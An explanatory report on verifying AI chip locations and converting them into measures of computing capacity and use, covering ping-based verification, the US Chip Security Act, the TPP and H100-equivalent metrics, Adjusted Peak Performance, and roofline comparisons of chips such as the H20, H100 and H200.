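# From Verified AI Chip Locations to Computing Capacity and Actual Use

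## What does a verified chip location establish, and what do agreements seek to limit?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for the arithmetic of machine learning, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers (matrices). It performs thousands of multiplications at once, whereas a conventional processor handles a few streams of instructions at a time. This makes it well suited to training advanced AI models and running them afterwards (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), and others include Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. Only a few companies can manufacture such chips, and developers of the largest models need tens of thousands of them.

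A chip is a physical object with a serial number, so a government can count it or forbid its export, which is much harder to do with software. Since 2022 the United States has required licences to export certain advanced chips to China, and much of the current work on locating chips comes from efforts to enforce those controls. Designers of international agreements on AI would like to use the same information to check how much computing capacity a country has and what it does with it. Those checks require several facts that a location check does not supply.

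### What a location check contains

Location verification checks that an identified chip is in a claimed place. A successful check establishes the chip's identity, its approximate location and the time of the check. The identity is usually established using a secret cryptographic key inside the chip. The location is a region, often hundreds of kilometres across. The result applies only to the time of the check, since someone could move the chip the next morning.

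The leading remote method measures signal delay. A server at a known position, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the landmark checks the signature and records the elapsed time, t. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip is at most c × t / 2 from the landmark, where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply after 2 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 300 kilometres of a landmark in Tokyo, and no part of China is that near. Optical fibre, routers and the chip itself add delay, so the true distance is normally well below the bound. Each landmark's bound defines a circle around it, and the chip lies where the circles overlap. An operator who delays the reply can make the chip appear farther away than it is, but never nearer. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from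 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), discusses such delay attacks and uses Japan and China as its case study.

The key is a weaker part of this scheme than the physics, because someone who extracts it from a chip can put it in a different machine near the landmark. The timing will then reflect that machine's location, not the chip's. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel treat this as a real vulnerability where an adversary has physical access. They propose identifying each GPU by small differences in its hardware, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. The tests were small, though, and a national register would have to distinguish a very large number of chips of the same model.

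In *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compare ways to verify chip location on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. They prefer signal timing, which they call ping-based location verification, to other geolocation mechanisms, inventory software, and inspections by mail or video, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. A companion CSET piece finds pings more cost-effective than inspections, with a small number of inspections as a supplement. Being able to check many chips matters because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces the export controls, has very limited resources, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

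CSET's researchers think the cost of location checks would be feasible but "non-trivial", and that the checks would help by generating leads for investigators and raising smugglers' costs. They also think the checks have significant shortcomings that have had too little attention. They want one body to keep a record of every chip's intended location, even as chips change hands, and a certified third party to run the servers, so that no company with a stake in the results operates the system.

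An investigator looking for leads can tolerate a system that misses some smuggled chips and flags some silent chips that turn out to be in a repair shop. Both errors are more serious when the system is used to count chips and compare the total with a legal limit.

### What the Chip Security Act would make anyone report

The United States is close to writing such checks into law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 (Center for Strategic and International Studies, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a House version on March 26, 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, whose approval was the last the sponsors needed, agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*,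 2026). By December 9, the House's final version of that bill included the Act. It was not yet law, but The Business Times expected Congress to pass it within days (*New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

The technology's readiness is disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports both statements and notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's version.

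*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) set out a full version of the Act on June 28, though the December wording may differ. This version would give the Secretary of Commerce a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go to a foreign country or change hands within one. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. A ping through a trusted landmark server would qualify, as would periodic on-site audits or periodic statements by a reliable company, normally one headquartered in the United States, that all its chips are accounted for. A "verified location" under the Act could therefore rest on a timed cryptographic exchange with one chip or on a company's signed statement about thousands.

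The reporting duties are looser than the phrase "chip tracking" suggests. The final rule *may* require companies to inform BIS if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a mechanism still fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, including when there is evidence of tampering. A chip that passes its check generates no report to the government. The original 2025 bill would have made reporting mandatory when exporters had credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use.

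Huizenga's text also allows, but does not require, the Secretary to keep a record of covered chips abroad, with the location and current end-user of each, and to demand the information for it from anyone in the supply chain, from designer to distributor. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which estimates the cost of the March version, treats the duty to answer such requests as a mandate on private firms, but expects it to cost them little because they would have the information at hand. If the Secretary never builds the record, the Act will produce isolated alerts and no list from which anyone could calculate a total.

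The reporting provisions do not require information about a chip's speed, its hours of operation, the number of operations it performed or the program it ran. The requirements do not apply to chips inside the United States, and the text does not direct the Secretary to require kill switches or location mechanisms that need physical changes to the hardware. Supporters see this narrowness as a virtue. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, assures critics that ping software would not reveal what models a chip is training, what data it is processing or what computations it is running. Companies already collect some operational data for their own purposes, and Nvidia has said it will require some foreign cloud customers to adopt its Fleet Intelligence tracking software, but the Act does not turn such data into evidence about use.

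### From presence to purpose

Suppose a verifier, the party that checks compliance, obtains a good list of located chips from a prover, the party under inspection. To judge AI development from this list, the verifier has to establish six things in order, each of which requires a fact that the previous one doesn't provide.

| Step | What the verifier can then state | The missing fact |
|---|---|---|
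| Presence | This chip was near this place at this time | A trustworthy link between the key and the physical chip |
| Peak performance | The chip could do so many operations per second | Its exact model and configuration, and the number format |
| Powered and working | The chip could run at that rate where it stands | Electricity, cooling, a functioning server and network, no faults |
| Active | The chip ran for so many hours | A record of when it was busy |
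| Operations performed | The chip did so many operations | The share of its peak rate that it reached in those hours |
| Purpose | The operations trained a model, served users or did something else | Evidence about the program, the data and the customer |

Some of these are easy to establish. If the manufacturer's records tie a chip's identity to a model number, its peak performance follows from a data sheet or from a regulatory score such as total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in US export rules. A reply to a ping also gives a little evidence about power, since a chip in a crate cannot reply. But a reply takes a fraction of a second and uses almost none of the chip's arithmetic units, so a site could switch on its whole stock once a month for the check and keep it off the rest of the time. An inventory audit gives no evidence about power. A missing reply is also hard to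 interpret, because the chip may be broken, switched off or in another country.

A chip's verified location is weakest as evidence of what its computing is for. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes checks on where a chip is, who acquires or accesses it, and what the computing is for. Chinese firms already rent time on advanced chips in overseas data centres, and the AI Overwatch Act, another bill in the defence package, aims to stop this workaround. Every chip in such a data centre can pass its location check while working for a customer in the country that the export rule was meant to exclude.

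### Rules on capacity and rules on use

How much a verifier must establish depends on what the rule limits. Export controls regulate where chips go and who gets them, so confirming a chip's location covers a good part of what the verifier needs to check. A capacity rule applies to the computing a party could do, whether or not the machines are running, while a use rule applies to the computing it actually did, usually for a stated purpose such as training a model.

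Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, had a rule on capacity that required anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power to the government. The interim threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, about a hundred thousand Nvidia H100s at their 16-bit peak. The European Union's AI Act has a rule on use. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The developer then has to notify the European Commission and take on extra duties. Neither threshold is a ban, but an international agreement could cap either capacity or use, and it would face the same measurement problem.

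The American number is a rate and the European number is a quantity, and only time and utilization (the share of the peak rate that goes into useful work) connect them:

10^20 FLOP per second × 250,000 seconds × 0.4 = 10^25 FLOP

At an assumed utilization of 40%, a cluster exactly at the American threshold would reach the European one in 250,000 seconds, a little under three days. A cluster a tenth of that size would need about 29 days, so its owner could train a model above the European threshold within a month without being subject to the American reporting duty. Conversely, a very large cluster used all year to answer users' questions performs no training operations. A verifier who knows only the chip models and locations does not know how long the chips spent training or at what utilization, so the number of training operations could be anything from zero to the peak rate multiplied by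 the elapsed time.

Location is more useful for checking a capacity rule, though it is not enough there too. Executive Order 14110 counted machines together only if they were in a single data centre and shared a fast network. A ping that places two chips within 300 kilometres of Tokyo cannot show whether they share a building or a network, but an on-site inspector could.

Under either kind of rule, the total covers only the chips that the verifier knows about. CSET considers it indisputable that smugglers divert AI chips to China, but says the exact volume is unknown. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced restricted Nvidia chips that still reach China through university purchases and transshipment in Southeast Asia. An American register would also leave out foreign-designed chips. For example, CSIS cites an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million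 chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies. If an agreement capped a country at 10^21 operations per second and its known chips came to 6 × 10^20, it would comply only if its unknown chips came to no more than 4 × 10^20, which pings to the known chips cannot establish, however accurate they are.

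## How is a chip's performance expressed as one number?

To add up the capacity of different chips, a verifier needs a common unit. Executive Order 14110 uses operations per second, but a chip has a different rate for each number format it supports. Formats differ mainly in width, the number of binary digits (bits) used to hold a number. A 16-bit number is more precise than an 8-bit one, but a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers takes up more of the chip, so fewer of them fit. AI models still work well with imprecise numbers, and recent generations of chips have added narrower, faster formats.

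Nvidia's H100 peaks at about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Reaching the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second therefore takes half as many H100s at 8 bits as at 16 bits. The spread is much wider for Rubin, the generation after Nvidia's Blackwell chips, with preliminary figures from Nvidia of 4,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 17,500 trillion at 8 bits and 35,000 trillion at 4 bits. Reaching the threshold would take 25,000 Rubin chips at 16 bits and fewer than 3,000 at 4 bits.

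US export law expresses a chip's performance as a single figure by multiplying its calculation rate by the width, in bits, of the numbers it processes. *AI Chip Sales*, a database in which the research group Epoch AI estimates the world's stock of AI chips, instead compares all chips at 8 bits. The two methods agree on most chips but differ by 50% on Nvidia's B300.

### Total processing performance

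The definition of TPP is in Technical Note 2 to entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, which lists the goods whose export may require a licence. BIS introduced it in October 2023, in a rule available from GovInfo, to replace an earlier score that the law firm Baker McKenzie gives as "bits x TOPS". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) repeats the formula unchanged:

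TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

The calculation is done for each processing unit on the chip, and the results are summed. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate computes D = A × B + C, multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a third. Matrix multiplication consists almost entirely of this step, because each entry in the result is a running total of products. For example, to multiply the row (2, 3) by the column (4, 5), a chip performs two multiply-accumulates: 2 × 4 + 0 = 8, then 3 × 5 + 8 = 23.

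The formula includes a 2 because the industry conventionally counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so the example above contains four operations. Data sheets normally do the same, so the rate they list, in TOPS (trillions of operations per second) or teraFLOPS (trillions of floating-point operations per second), already equals 2 × MacTOPS. TPP is that rate multiplied by the bit length.

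Bit length is the width of the wider of the two numbers being multiplied, so multiplying a 4-bit number by a 16-bit number counts as a 16-bit operation. The running total is often wider, but its width does not count. Halving the width usually doubles the rate, so multiplying the rate by the width offsets most of the advantage of narrow formats. The strictest tier of controls starts at a TPP of 4,800, which a chip can reach with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

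Three further rules determine which rate goes into the formula. The rate must be the theoretical maximum, which BIS takes to be the highest value the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. If a chip supports several widths, the highest TPP counts. The rate must also be for dense matrices, even if the chip runs faster on sparse ones.

A sparse matrix has many zero entries. Some chips can skip the multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a regular pattern, and manufacturers then quote a rate that includes the skipped operations. According to Nvidia, this rate is double the standard, or dense, rate on the H100. Using the dense rate is sensible because the chip never performs the extra operations.

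Data sheets make TPP easy to miscalculate. Nvidia's specifications for the H100 list 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but the rate without sparsity is half that, according to a footnote in the data sheet. Anyone who misses the footnote will calculate a TPP of 31,664 instead of 15,832. Anyone who also applies the formula's factor of 2, which the listed rate already includes, will get 63,328.

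The word "chip" can cause a similar error. A Blackwell GPU is a package containing two dies, the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs in 2025, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* points out that he was counting dies. The number of packages was 3 million. Data sheets give performance per package, so a verifier who multiplied that figure by the number of dies would double the total.

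The American rules also use performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its logic dies in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 is also in the strictest tier if its performance density is 5.92 or more. Baker McKenzie explains that the 2023 changes aimed to stop buyers from getting around the limits with a larger number of smaller chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set a TPP threshold of 21,000, combined with a limit on memory bandwidth, to separate chips that the US may license for China case by case from those it presumes to deny. Under the current regulations, as CustomsMobile reproduces them, an applicant for an AI chip licence must already give the total TPP of all the chips in each item.

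### The formula applied to real chips

The table below applies the formula to eight chips. The H100's rates come from Nvidia's specifications, and the H200 has the same rates, since the two differ mainly in memory. The B200's rates come from Nvidia's *DGX B200 Datasheet* (2026), which covers a system of eight GPUs, and the B300's come from a similar Nvidia table for eight GPUs. Epoch AI provides the figures for the A100 and the two Huawei chips. It also cites a report by the analysts Bernstein for the H20's TPP of 2,368, which implies an 8-bit rate of 296 trillion.

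| Chip | Dense peak rate, trillion operations per second | TPP | TPP relative to the H100 | H100-equivalents at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 624 at 8 bits | 4,992 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia H100 (SXM version) | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 at 8 bits | 2,368 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 at 8 bits | 36,000 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
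| Nvidia B300 | 13,500 at 4 bits; 4,500 at 8 bits | 54,000 | 3.41 | 2.27 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 320 at 16 bits | 5,120 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 800 at 16 bits | 12,800 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The A100's TPP is only 4% above the 4,800 threshold. The H20, a much weaker version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which one of the tests for the lower tier of controls begins. The other test for that tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2. A chip with the H20's TPP falls outside this test if its logic dies cover more than 740 square millimetres (2,368 / 3.2).

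A chip's model name is not always enough to look up its TPP, because versions of the same model can differ. The H100's 15,832 is for the SXM version, which plugs into a special server board. The version on a standard expansion card (PCIe) has a dense 8-bit rate of 1,513 trillion operations per second and a TPP of about 12,100, and the H100 NVL has a TPP of about 13,400. A register that recorded only "H100" could overstate the TPP of a fleet of PCIe cards by 31%.

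The figures for Chinese chips are less certain. Epoch AI uses 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second as the usual figure for the Ascend 910B, but found specifications for its variants ranging from 280 to 400 trillion. The corresponding TPPs run from 4,480 to 6,400, on both sides of the American threshold. The 910C has no published 8-bit rate, so Epoch AI assumes that it is about twice the 16-bit rate. The figures for the Siyuan 590, from the Beijing company Cambricon, are even less certain. One analyst report puts its TPP at 4,493. A published 8-bit rate of 512 trillion implies 4,096, and a 16-bit rate of 345 trillion, from a slide reportedly shown in a talk by the company's co-founder, implies 5,520. The highest of these three TPPs is 35% above the lowest.

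TPP thus depends on what the manufacturer reports, and under an international agreement the manufacturer might belong to the side being inspected. Before the US will consider licensing H200-class chips for China, the exporter must now have an independent laboratory confirm the TPP and other specifications. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial ties to the parties. It can test a representative sample from a batch, so the cost need not grow with every chip.

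Another American rule offers a rough physical check. When a foundry makes an advanced chip for a designer that BIS has not approved, it must presume that the chip falls in the strictest tier. In some circumstances the foundry or the packaging company can rebut this presumption by attesting that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Either company can estimate the number by multiplying each die's area by the transistor density of the manufacturing process. Inspectors with a sample of an unfamiliar chip could make the same estimate without relying on the designer's data sheet, although it would not give them the chip's TPP.

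### H100-equivalents

TPP values have no everyday meaning, and most public estimates of computing capacity use the H100-equivalent instead. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (dense 8-bit rate / 1,979 trillion per second)

Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's 8-bit rate, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's Trainium2 has about two thirds of the H100's rate, so about 1.5 Trainium2s equal one H100-equivalent. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and because a familiar chip is easier to picture than a total of operations per second. It chose the 8-bit rate because it understands that 8-bit formats are now widely used to run models and, at the major AI companies, to train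 them.

A figure in H100-equivalents means little unless it states the numerical precision used for the comparison. By Nvidia's preliminary figures, a Rubin chip equals 8.8 H100s at 8 bits but only 4.0 at 16 bits, so two analysts could publish correct totals for the same data centre of Rubin chips that differ by more than a factor of two.

Even "8-bit" is ambiguous, because a chip can have one rate for floating-point numbers (FP8) and another for integers (INT8). Floating-point formats can represent a wider range of values, while the values in integer formats are evenly spaced. The H100 runs both at the same speed, but Glenn Lockwood's reference page on the B300 gives that chip a dense rate of 4,500 trillion operations per second for FP8 and 154 trillion for INT8. An agreement that specified INT8 would therefore rate a B300 at less than a tenth of an H100. One that specified FP8 would have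 no rate for the A100, which predates Nvidia's support for that format. Epoch AI avoids both problems by accepting either format.

Epoch AI's measure and TPP give the same ranking as long as halving the width doubles the rate. The B200 fits this pattern exactly. Its dense rates are 2,250 trillion at 16 bits, 4,500 trillion at 8 bits and 9,000 trillion at 4 bits, so multiplying the rate in trillions by the width gives 36,000 for all three formats.

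The B300 does not fit the pattern because Nvidia raised its dense 4-bit rate by half but left its 8-bit rate unchanged, so the 4-bit rate is three times the 8-bit rate. TPP uses the highest product of rate and bit length, 13,500 × 4 = 54,000, which is 3.41 times the H100's TPP. Epoch AI's method ignores the 4-bit format and rates the B300 at 2.27 times the H100, the same as the B200. For the GB300, a higher-power version of the same chip, Lockwood lists 15,000 trillion dense operations per second at 4 bits and 5,000 trillion at 8 bits. Those rates raise the two scores to 3.79 and 2.53, so the TPP score is still 50% higher.

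Suppose one country has 100,000 B300s and another has 150,000 B200s. Each country's chips have a total TPP of 5.4 billion. In Epoch AI's units, the first country has 227,000 H100-equivalents and the second has 341,000. A treaty that promised the two countries equal capacity would therefore be satisfied if capacity were measured in TPP, but badly violated if it were measured in H100-equivalents.

Halving the sparse rate gives the dense rate for the H100 and the B200, but not for the B300. Systems of eight B200s and eight B300s have the same sparse 4-bit rate, 144,000 trillion operations per second, but their dense rates are 72,000 and 108,000 trillion. Halving the B300's sparse rate would understate its TPP by a third.

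A chip can also score lower relative to the H100 in Epoch AI's units than in TPP. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses its rate in a wider format. A chip that performed 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and had no faster mode would count as half an H100 in Epoch AI's units, although its TPP would equal the H100's.

TPP is safer than a fixed format for a legal cap on capacity. It covers any new format automatically, so a designer cannot add a very fast 4-bit mode and keep the old score. However, an owner of B300s whose models all run at 8 bits has to count 50% more capacity than those models can use. A fixed format is better for estimating how much work a fleet could do, if the work runs in that format. Eight bits may not remain the right choice for long, since Nvidia now advertises a separate 4-bit rate for training on Rubin. The two measures agree again on Rubin, because its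 dense 4-bit rate is exactly twice its 8-bit rate.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

Before they had to rate AI chips, U.S. export officials rated computers, using a formula called Composite Theoretical Performance from August 1991 until April 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains that by the end, the formula greatly overrated machines built from ordinary processors, compared with the specialized supercomputers that mattered more for national security. It sometimes required confidential details of a computer's design, and even then experts had trouble agreeing on the result. In 2005 the United States and Japan proposed a replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, accepted it unanimously.

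APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is each processor's peak rate on numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions of floating-point additions and multiplications per second. The weighting factor W is 0.9 for vector processors, which have built-in instructions for calculating with long rows of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraflops. The 0.9 reflects the share of peak performance that vector machines had reached in practice on "applications of interest", so APP crudely accounts for real efficiency.

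The weighting could reverse the ranking of two machines by peak performance. The guide calculates the APP of two supercomputers made by Cray. The XT3 used 4,096 ordinary AMD processors, each running at 2.6 billion cycles per second and performing two operations per cycle. It had a peak of 21.3 teraflops and an APP of 0.3 × 21.3 = 6.4. The X1E used 1,024 vector processors, which ran at only 1.13 billion cycles per second but performed 16 operations per cycle. Its peak was lower, at 18.4 teraflops, but its APP was 0.9 × 18.4 = 16.6, more than two and a half times the XT3's.

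TPP has no such factor, so it counts operations at the theoretical peak equally whether a chip normally reaches 60% of that peak or 20%. TPP also counts in full the operations on short numbers that AI chips are now built to perform. APP excludes these operations, and a processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers has an APP of zero. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) noted that the formula before APP took them into account.

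APP is still in force, and Intel and AMD (2026) publish it for their processors, but it would be almost useless for AI chips. Nvidia cut the 64-bit rate of an eight-GPU system from 296 teraflops to 10 between the B200 and the B300. With the factor of 0.3, the APP of a single GPU would fall from 11.1 to about 0.4, although its TPP rises by half. AMD's EPYC 9965, a conventional server processor, has an APP of 5.4, which is higher than the B300's would be even if the B300 qualified for the vector factor.

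TPP measures a single chip, whereas APP measures a computer, which can include thousands of processors if a specially designed network joins them. Processors connected by standard networks such as Ethernet or InfiniBand are not counted together, so the APP of an Ethernet cluster is that of its fastest machine. Under this rule, an entire AI data centre with such a network would have the same APP as one server.

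The weighting is the part of APP worth borrowing. Negotiators who wanted a unit closer to delivered work could give each family of AI chips a factor for the share of its peak that it reaches on real models. The 2006 factors were easy to apply because the two classes depended on features anyone could look up in a manual. A factor for an AI chip would need measurements of real workloads, which the chip's owner is best placed to make and may have reason to understate. The factor would also change with software. According to the 2006 guide, better compilers and tuning could double the performance of some applications on the same machine.

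## When does one number misstate what a chip can do?

TPP and the H100-equivalent both measure how fast a chip can do arithmetic. But a chip has to fetch numbers from its memory before it can multiply them, and in some AI work the fetching takes far longer than the multiplying. In that work, a chip with slow arithmetic and fast memory can keep up with one that has several times its TPP. Nvidia's H20, for example, has 15% of the H100's TPP but about 20% more memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between a chip's memory and its arithmetic units.

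### The roofline relation

How much the memory matters depends on a program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte (eight bits) of data it moves to or from memory. If a chip moves 3 trillion bytes per second and the program performs 10 operations per byte, the chip cannot perform more than 30 trillion operations per second, because the data for any more would not arrive in time. It also cannot exceed its peak rate. So:

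attainable rate = the lesser of peak rate and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Engineers call this the roofline model because a graph of the attainable rate rises in a straight line with intensity, then goes flat at the peak. The line flattens at the ridge point, an intensity equal to the peak rate divided by the bandwidth. Programs with lower intensity are limited by memory, and those with higher intensity by arithmetic. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) puts the ridge point at about 590 operations per byte for the H100 and 74 for the H20, both at 8 bits. The figure varies with the number format and the version of the chip. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) gives 214 for an H100 NVL at 16 bits.

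A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. An 8-bit weight takes up one byte, and the chip uses it for one multiplication and one addition, so the intensity is 2 operations per byte. At that intensity, an H100, which moves 3.35 trillion bytes per second, can perform at most 6.7 trillion operations per second, or a third of one percent of its peak.

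Operators raise the intensity by serving many users in one batch, so that each weight the chip reads contributes to a token for every user. By this simple reckoning, an H20 reaches its ridge point with 37 users and an H100 with about 295. Real workloads require more users because the chip must also reread each conversation's stored intermediate results for every token. These results cannot be shared between users, and they grow as the conversation gets longer. Many large models also use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, so different users' tokens need different weights. For a DeepSeek model with 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for each token, Liu calculates an intensity of only about 11 when 16 H20s serve 64 users with long conversations.

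Reading a prompt is different because the model already has all the words and can process them together. The chip then uses each weight for thousands of tokens, and the intensity in Liu's example is around 1,000. Training also processes whole texts in large batches, so arithmetic usually limits its speed.

### The H20 against the H100

The table applies the roofline relation to the two chips at 8 bits, with peaks of 296 and 1,979 trillion operations per second and bandwidths of 4.0 and 3.35 trillion bytes per second.

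| Operations per byte | Typical work | H20, trillion operations per second | H100, trillion operations per second | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Generating text for one user | 8 | 6.7 | 119% |
| 11 | Generating text for 64 users, in Liu's example | 44 | 37 | 119% |
| 88 | The point at which the two chips are equal | 296 | 295 | 100% |
| 300 | Generating text in very large batches | 296 | 1,005 | 29% |
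| 1,000 | Reading prompts, training | 296 | 1,979 | 15% |

The 15% TPP ratio is therefore correct for the last row but wrong by a factor of eight for the first. These figures are upper limits, and measured results fit the pattern less neatly. Most published tests use the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia sold in China until the US banned it in October 2023.

*AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost per token of the H20 and H800 on models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights. Dividing each chip's hourly rent ($1.85 for the H20 and $5.28 for the H800) by its cost per token gives its relative speed. On all three models, an H20 generated text at about 95% of an H800's speed but trained at only 11%. The paper lists the H800 at 756 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 2 trillion bytes per second of bandwidth, so this is a slower version than the one that matches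 the H100. Peak arithmetic would predict that an H20 runs at 20% of this H800's speed on both tasks, and bandwidth would predict 200% for generation. The H20 fell short of the arithmetic prediction in training, partly because spreading the job over more chips caused additional problems.

*RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same in total, on tasks that an 8-billion-weight model practised as part of its training. On a game with many turns, which involved a lot of prompt reading, the two H800s took as little as 53% as long as the six H20s. On mathematics problems with long answers, the H20s took 49% to 79% as long as the H800s. One H20 was therefore worth as little as 18% of an H800 on the game, and 42% to 68% on the mathematics problems.

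Larger batches weaken the H20 relative to the H100 in text generation too. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Together with SGLang*, ran DeepSeek-R1 on H20s at the Chinese company Ant Group. With prompts of 4,096 tokens, each eight-chip server read 16,500 tokens per second and generated 5,700. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), a server with eight H100s read 52,300 tokens per second and generated 22,300. The H20 server's reading speed was therefore 32% of the H100 server's, and its generating speed was 26%. These ratios are rough because the H100 test used prompts half as long and far more chips, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also found that the H20's arithmetic speed became the limit at large batch sizes.

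The opposite extreme is serving a single user. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) compares the H20 with the B300, which has about 23 times its TPP. With a batch of one, the best results were 384 tokens per second on B300s and 271 on H20s with faster memory than the standard version, so the B300s were 1.42 times as fast. That is much closer to the ratio of their memory bandwidths, 1.67, than to the ratio of their TPP. Few operators would dedicate eight chips to one user, so this test favors the H20 more than typical use would.

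A verifier converting 100,000 H20s into H800 equivalents could therefore get a total as low as 11,000 or as high as 95,000, depending on which measurement they used.

Even chips with identical TPPs can differ in memory capacity and bandwidth. The H200 has the same arithmetic performance as the H100, but *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists 141 gigabytes of memory at 4.8 trillion bytes per second for the H200 and 80 gigabytes at 3.35 trillion for the H100. The research firm SemiAnalysis publishes benchmark results for both chips in *Llama 3.3 70B · Chip comparison*, *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Chip comparison*, *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* and *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*, as well as in a similar comparison for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

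| Model | Speed each user receives, tokens per second | H100, tokens per second per chip | H200, tokens per second per chip | H200 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | One of three tested speeds | 6,362 | 6,798 | 1.07 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 | 1,848 | 3,310 | 1.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58 | 1,171 | 2,516 | 2.15 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 86 | 6,053 | 19,260 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 | 74 | 982 | 13 |

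Memory capacity probably explains much of the last result. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, but eight H100s have only 640, so an operator using H100s has to split the model across servers. The gap narrows if users accept slower responses. The highest throughput in the same tests was 2,965 tokens per second on an H200 and 1,376 on an H100, a ratio of 2.2.

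### Links between chips

Chips that run a model together have to exchange intermediate results, and neither TPP nor memory bandwidth measures the speed of the links between them. Liu calculates that 16 H20s need at least 4.9 milliseconds to produce a token for a single user, of which 4.0 milliseconds is delay in starting 122 exchanges between the chips, so faster arithmetic would hardly help. A chip with a higher TPP can also have slower links. The H800 that Zhang and colleagues describe has the H100's full arithmetic rate, but the links within its servers run at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H20.

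Links between chips matter most when each chip has little memory. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied eight hardware platforms and found that holding one 70-billion-weight model takes from 2 to 576 chips, depending on the platform. The chip from the American company Groq has about a tenth of the H100's peak arithmetic, but keeps its data in fast memory on the chip itself. It was among the best platforms for generating text when the calculation ignored the time chips spend communicating with each other, but not when the calculation included it.

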